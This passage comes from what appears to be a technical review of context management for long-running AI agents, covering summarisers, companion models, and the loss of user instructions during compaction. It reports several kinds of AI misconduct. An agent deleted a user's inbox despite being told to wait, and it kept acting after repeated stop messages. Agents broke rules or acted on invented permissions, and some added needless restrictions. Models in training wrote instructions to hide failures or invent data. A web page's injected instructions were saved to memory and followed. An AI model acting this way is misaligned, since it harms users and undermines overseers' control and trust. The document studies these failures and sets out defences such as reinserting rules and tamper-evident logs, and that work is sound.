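|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

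In one conversation, a customer claimed Gold status with an airline, but the records showed an ordinary membership. Working alone, Sonnet paid compensation based on the claim. When Sonnet had the companion, the companion reminded it to rely on the records.

Sonnet's gains may come partly from a stronger model's help. When Opus was both agent and companion, the gain on Terminal-Bench was two tasks out of 85. A weak companion can also reduce performance. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B companion lowered a larger Qwen agent's average reward from 0.709 to 0.693, and training the companion raised the reward to 0.734.

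Tests of other versions of the design cast doubt on how much it matters that the companion can stay silent and has a memory bank. On τ²-Bench, the full companion raised Sonnet's score to 61.2% in this comparison, and one that had to give a reminder at every step raised it to 61.5%. A companion with no memory bank, which saw only the recent conversation, still raised it to 60.8%, so most of the benefit may come from a second opinion. Showing Sonnet the whole memory bank at every step raised the score only to 58.6%.

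Wu and colleagues give no figures for cost or delay, but the cost could be high. At each step of the bug hunt, the companion would read about 8,000 tokens for the latest eight messages and another 2,000 for instructions and the memory bank. Few of these 10,000 tokens would come from the cache, because the window keeps moving. Over 60 steps, the companion's input would cost 600,000 units at the agent's prices, more than the 474,000 the agent spends on its own input.

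### A summariser that works in the background

*COMEM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a companion model mainly to save time. A model slows down as its context grows, because it has to load the stored computation for the whole context to produce each new token. In CoMem, a small model, Qwen3-4B, reads the history and writes summaries of up to 2,048 tokens while the agent keeps working.

The harness starts a new summary every *k* steps. Until that summary is ready, the agent uses the previous one and the full text of the steps after it. With *k* = 4 in the bug hunt, the agent at call 30 would see a summary of calls 1 to 24 and the full text of calls 25 to 29. The agent never waits for the summariser, but its summary is always a few steps out of date. Each new summary also invalidates the agent's prompt cache.

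Only the summariser is trained, while the agent stays frozen. The researchers record what the agent does with its full history, then show it a candidate summary and the recent steps instead. The reward is higher the more closely the agent's next action matches the recorded one. SuffiCE uses a similar standard. Both methods also reward summaries that preserve the agent's mistakes.

| Agent on SWE-bench Verified | Full history | Recent steps only | Untrained summariser | Trained summariser | Speed-up, trained |
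|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 40.4% | not reported | 29.9% | 41.0% | 1.45× |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 57.2% | 46.6% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 1.43× |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.0% | 59.4% | 58.3% | 62.7% | 2.08× |

*Speed-ups are for batches of 128 tasks, on the faster of two server set-ups.*

The two stronger agents scored more than six points lower than when they kept everything. Using the untrained summariser was worse than having no summary. Showing only the recent steps already made both agents about 1.5 times as fast, so for Qwen3-Coder-Max the summaries improved accuracy but not speed. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare CoMem with clearing old tool results, which often reduces accuracy only slightly on this benchmark.

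The time saved also depends on how busy the server is. When 16 agents ran at once, a step took 28.4 seconds with CoMem and 28.9 without it. When 64 ran at once, a step took 52.3 seconds with CoMem and 88.8 without it. CoMem is therefore more useful to a company running many agents than to someone running one.

Updating the summary more often kept it more up to date but made the agent reprocess its context more often. GLM-4.7 solved 64.2% of tasks with an update every two steps, 62.7% with one every four and 60.2% with one every 16. On BrowseComp, where web pages fill the history with irrelevant text, CoMem raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 28.1% to 32.0%.

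The trained summariser also worked outside its training conditions. GLM-4.7 solved 62.4% of tasks with the summariser in a different harness, and 61.9% with one trained for Qwen3-Coder-Max. A single summariser can serve about 300 agents, so a company could train one and share it.

### Choosing what the agent sees at each step

The Adaptive Context Elasticizer, or *ACE* (Liao, Long and colleagues, 2026), stores every step twice, in full and as a short abstract written by GPT-4o. Before each new step, the agent's model, in a separate call, reads the task and all the abstracts, then chooses whether the agent sees each earlier step in full, as an abstract or not at all. The agent always sees the latest step in full. The stored text never changes, so ACE can reverse a choice later. For example, it can hide the file from call 5 at call 10 and show it again at call 20, when the agent has to edit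 it.

| ReAct agent on GAIA | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 38.8% | 46.1% |
| Keep only the last five steps | 37.0% | 43.0% |
| Keep the last five and summarise the rest | 40.0% | 38.8% |
| ACE | 42.4% | 52.7% |
| ACE without the option to drop a step | 37.0% | 47.3% |
| ACE without full text, except for the latest step | 27.3% | 37.6% |

The last row suggests that access to the original text matters most. ACE made less difference on other tests. In online shopping, GPT-4.1 had a lower success rate with ACE (20.8%) than without it (22.8%), although its average score for partial success rose slightly.

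Like ACM's archive, ACE can miss a detail that the abstracts omit, because the model that chooses the agent's context doesn't see the full text. ACE also adds two model calls to every step, and the agent has to wait for the one that chooses its context. Liao and colleagues report that the agent's inputs are shorter, but they don't report the delay or the total cost. Changing the form of an early step also disrupts the prompt cache, as a rolling window does.

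### The case for and against a separate manager

A separate manager works with models that developers can't retrain, since the Proactive Memory Agent and ACE both improved the scores of closed models. CoMem provides the main evidence that running the manager in parallel saves time.

A separate manager may also help by keeping the worker from being distracted, but this is harder to test. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) came closest, by comparing a single agent that had the management functions as tools with a system that split the same functions among separate agents. In that system, a Main Agent does the work while a Meta-Thinker watches for loops, misused tools and signs that the task is finished, without making the Main Agent wait. When the Meta-Thinker intervenes, a Context Manager writes a new brief from the saved notes, the latest steps and the Meta-Thinker's advice.

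| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with search and browsing | 16.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| With a tool for reviewing its reasoning | 26.4% | 61.6% | 20.6% |
| With a context tool as well | 29.8% | 63.1% | 28.4% |
| COMPASS, separate agents | 35.4% | 67.8% | 31.7% |

On BrowseComp, the tools account for 13.0 points of the improvement and separation for 5.6. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, separation added 3.5 points. Wan and colleagues didn't give the single agent and COMPASS equal token budgets, so some of the gain from separation could come from extra computation. Separating only the Meta-Thinker may not help, since COMPASS without the Context Manager scored 26.4%, the same as one agent with the reviewing tool.

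ToolSelf did worse when a separate copy of the model wrote its configurations. However, that copy had only summaries, whereas COMPASS's Context Manager reads the latest steps directly. This difference suggests that a separate manager is worth having only if it can read the original record.

None of these studies isolates the value of a fresh view of mistakes. The memory-free companion's result is encouraging, but Opus was advising the weaker Sonnet, so the benefit may have come from Opus's greater ability. A fair test would use one model as both worker and reviewer and vary only whether the reviewer sees the worker's full history.

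Separating the planner from the workers makes credit assignment harder, because a failed task could be the fault of the planner or of any worker. To narrow this down, Feng and colleagues have a model judge, whenever a worker asks for a change, whether the planner's earlier decision caused the problem. For example, the planner is at fault if it set a vague goal, but not if the user changed their mind. If the planner was at fault, the model writes a correction, and training moves the planner towards the decision it would have made if it had seen that correction. A small planner, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 49.2% on GAIA2 after training with these corrections and the final reward, compared with 46.1% after training with the final reward alone.

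### Hybrids

The working model can keep some decisions and hand over the rest. In POrchestra, the worker decides when to ask for a change and the planner decides what to change. In ACM, the agent uses its knowledge of its own progress to decide when to compress, and other model calls write the summary and search the archive.

Whether this saves money depends on the price of the second model. Suppose the agent in the bug hunt decides at call 30 to compress 60,000 tokens into a 2,000-token summary. If it writes the summary itself, as agents do in CTXAgent, it reads the history from its cache and pays about 16,000 units. A separate model has no cache of the history, so reading it and writing the summary would cost 70,000 units at the same prices. The separate model is cheaper only if its prices are below about 23% of the agent's.

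A developer who can train the agent may need the second model only temporarily. Gao and colleagues' coding agent learned from runs in which GPT-5.1 managed its context, and then did as well managing the context itself.

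## Instructions, facts and records lost in summaries

An agent that continues from a summary can't tell what the summary left out, whichever model wrote it. Suppose that at call 15 of the bug hunt, the user tells the agent to ask before changing anything in the data folder, because another team uses those files. The harness compacts the history at call 60. The summary covers the parser, the encoding warning and the next step, which is to make the data files decode correctly, but omits the user's instruction. At call 64 the agent converts the files to another encoding, and by call 70 all the tests pass. Nobody notices the mistake until the other team's program fails to read its data.

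A summary can also distort what it keeps:

| In the history | In the summary | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction to ask before changing data files | Nothing | Converts the files |
| A guess at call 10 that the parser cuts off long lines | "The parser cuts off long lines" | Works around a fault that doesn't exist |
| A decoding error at byte 48,213 | "A decoding error late in the file" | Searches for the position again |
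| A web page that advises turning off the encoding check | "Requirement: turn off the encoding check" | Turns it off, as if the user had asked |

### The OpenClaw email incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an agent had deleted Yue's email. Yue had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to a real inbox after weeks of trials in a test inbox. According to Fortune (2026), the agent deleted the entire inbox despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Tom's Hardware adds that Yue assigned it the real inbox while it was archiving old mail in other accounts.

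Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". Screenshots on the software developer Willison's blog show that at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm Yue told the agent to stop, but it kept running commands.

The extent of the damage and its cause are less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue's own diagnosis, which is plausible, is that the large inbox triggered a compaction in which the agent "lost my original instruction". One user suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue reported deleting all such instructions found in the agent's files, but said one might have been missed. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent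 carried on after three new messages telling it to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar situation 100 times with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent's instructions were to suggest email deletions and wait for approval. It never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when a message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction to wait was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with two of the 25 sessions where the instruction remained. The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but not that it caused Yue's.

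### How often restrictions survive

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, ConPACT. They inserted an instruction such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, then checked whether it was still there after compaction. On average, the methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the conditions. More instructions survived in shorter conversations, with around 90% kept in some tests at 10,000 tokens.

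In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what agents do after losing a rule. Each of nine tasks had a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, always obeyed the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. In a separate test with repeated compaction, violations rose to 78% after four rounds.

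The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately limited the summaries to far fewer words than deployed agents usually write, which makes the losses larger. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

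*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest series of compactions. Agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet, and the implementation had to be original. At each compaction, the harness replaced the whole history, including the task prompt, with a summary. The harness explicitly told the summariser to include constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65.

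| Model | Rules missing per summary, of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Part of the rise in omitted rules over successive compactions may come from the mix of models. Opus compacted far less often than the other two, so the later summaries come mostly from models that omitted more rules from the start. But omissions also accumulate, because each summary builds on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule.

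Task scores didn't reveal the problem, since they barely changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the number of compactions rose. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, whereas a rule about how to work may exist only in the context. Some agents cheated on the programming tasks, but they started before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain the cheating.

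Real sessions show the same pattern with smaller losses. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues found 269 user instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the context. The resulting summaries dropped 19% of them. They dropped only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The overall loss rate is much lower than in ConPACT, probably because users' instructions related to the work in progress, while many of ConPACT's had little to do with the surrounding text.

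### Invented rules and untrusted instructions

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that add permissions or restrictions. Each simulated office task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, and Chu checked the summaries against it. On new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained an invented restriction, while 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, contained a false permission. These figures are probably underestimates, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple rule had flagged.

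Some invented restrictions began as guesses. An agent could reason that it "might need approval" before publishing a page, and the summary would then list getting approval as a next step. Chu traced 46 of 64 invented restrictions to such guesses in earlier reasoning. The system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that explained where such requirements come from cut the rate of invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

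False permissions were rarer but more dangerous. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. Chu restarted the agent four times from the moment of compaction with this summary, and it renamed the folder in two of the runs. It never did so when neutral text replaced the false sentence. Across 30 summaries with false permissions, this change cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. In a later set, the number fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48. Both models are small, so the rates may not apply to leading models.

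Willison (2026), in *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries*, notes related behaviour at OpenAI, which caught models in training writing instructions that subverted their own later work. Chu cites another OpenAI report, in which the company flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries during training, and 0.27% of another's, for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

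Text from outside can enter a summary in the same way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory and later followed them on other websites. Once a model has paraphrased such text, the wording no longer shows that it came from a web page. Chen also found that text in a document could lead the summariser to omit a legitimate rule.

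### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of a summary's fidelity is whether it preserves exact values. Jithin VG and Ditto PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, describe a system that checks each summary for file paths, identifiers, error lines and numbers. If *L<sub>H</sub>* is the set of critical values in the history and *L<sub>s</sub>* the set in the summary, the summary's recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|L_H \cap L_s|}{|L_H|}$$

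The system also removes from the summary any value that doesn't appear in the source. All 134 summaries that agents used in the main test had a recall of 1.000, but the harness wrote 132 of them in the background, where it discards any summary that fails the check, so the share of summaries that failed would be more informative.

Checking for exact values also covers only part of what matters. The bug hunt's summary could score 1.000 by keeping the path of the data folder and the position of the decoding error, even if it dropped the instruction to ask first. To detect such losses, Wang and colleagues and Salle and colleagues use a judge model to check whether the meaning of each instruction is still in the summary. When a person labelled 110 of Salle and colleagues' summaries, most disagreements were over rules that the judge had counted as present and the person had not.

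Another approach is to ask the agent questions that require information from the history. Jithin VG and Ditto PS tried this with an earlier version of their system. A model with 1.2 billion parameters answered 33.5% of questions correctly from compacted sessions and 17.6% from the full history. A weak model can therefore answer better from a shorter context than from a complete one.

Wang and colleagues also measure whether the agent still follows an instruction. They offer it a permitted and a forbidden option, then calculate

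$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Each *c* is the share of choices that are permitted, measured with the summary, with no instruction, and with the instruction restated after the summary. If these shares are 59%, 50% and 95%, the summary has kept only 20% of the instruction's effect. The formula subtracts the no-instruction share because an agent with no instruction would still pick the permitted option about half the time.

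All these measures depend on a list of what the summary should contain, and someone has to write that list before knowing what the agent will need. A summary of the bug hunt could be accurate and include every instruction, yet omit that one test passed only on the second attempt, which would be the best clue if the fix later failed at random.

### Keeping restrictions in force

A harness can store instructions separately and reinsert them word for word after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Reinsertion added about 47 tokens per compaction. Keeping a rule in the system message, which many harnesses preserve, worked equally well.

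Chen's harness could already distinguish rules from other text. Wang and colleagues instead had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting instructions to a list. The list included 90–95% of these instructions, and adding it to the summaries raised the share of choices that were permitted from about 54% to 93–96%.

Reinserting an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox test with the instruction restated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. An agent can also act on a false statement in the summary even when the correct one is present. Chu planted a false approval in summaries, and agents acted on it in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions at the end lowered this only to 42, while replacing the false sentence with neutral text lowered it to 1. The stored list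 must also change when the user withdraws an instruction or an approval.

The harness can copy exact values directly instead of relying on a model to reproduce them. Bud ContextCompact's check serves a similar purpose, but there is little evidence of its effect on finished work. In long sessions on SWE-bench Verified, agents solved 53% of tasks with compaction and 41% without. That comparison doesn't isolate the check's effect, and the main benefit of compaction came from leaving the model more room to reason.

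Source labels are a defence against instructions from untrusted pages. The harness labels each piece of text with its origin as the text enters the context, then keeps the label in any summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of stored memories in which rewriting removed limits on how a claim could be used in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing each memory with a label of its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Labels work badly when one summary mixes sources, because a single web page can make the whole summary untrusted. A harness can avoid this by summarising the user's messages and web content separately.

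The strongest protection is a restriction that doesn't depend on the context. The harness in the bug hunt could keep the data folder read-only until the user approves a change, and an email tool could refuse to delete anything unless the harness has recorded an approval. The harness should also count how often the agent uses each approval, because an agent that retries or resumes a task may otherwise reuse it.

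Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that 84 to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness. Some instructions, such as to work in small steps, are hard to enforce in code, so the harness has to keep reinserting them into the context.

### Records outside the agent's control

If the agent converts the data files, the user will want to know whether it ignored the instruction or no longer had it. To find out, the user needs the original history, the summary and the text the model received at call 64. An archive that the agent can query may contain all three, but it isn't reliable evidence if the agent can also edit or delete its files, which could happen by accident while the agent is cleaning up a folder.

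Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a separate log that the agent cannot change. For each compaction, the log identifies the full transcript and lists which instructions and identifiers the summary kept or dropped. Each entry also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the content of entry *i*, then

$$h_i = \text{hash}(r_i,\, h_{i-1})$$

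Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An auditor can therefore detect the change unless someone has recalculated the whole chain.

In a test with 120 deliberately faulty runs, these records showed which step caused the fault 98.3% of the time, compared with 10.8 to 16.7% for conventional logs. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that the records were designed to capture, so the gap would probably be smaller for unexpected failures. Recording a compaction took about 82 microseconds, not counting the extra model call needed to check whether a paraphrased instruction had survived.

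The log omits anything the agent does through a channel that the harness doesn't record, and it doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole store. Full transcripts can also contain private data, so access to them needs its own limits.

People or monitoring software still have to examine the records. After incidents during internal use, OpenAI reported that its models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs, and it began monitoring whole trajectories. In Yue's case, a complete record would show whether the summary had omitted the instruction and whether the three messages to stop reached the model.
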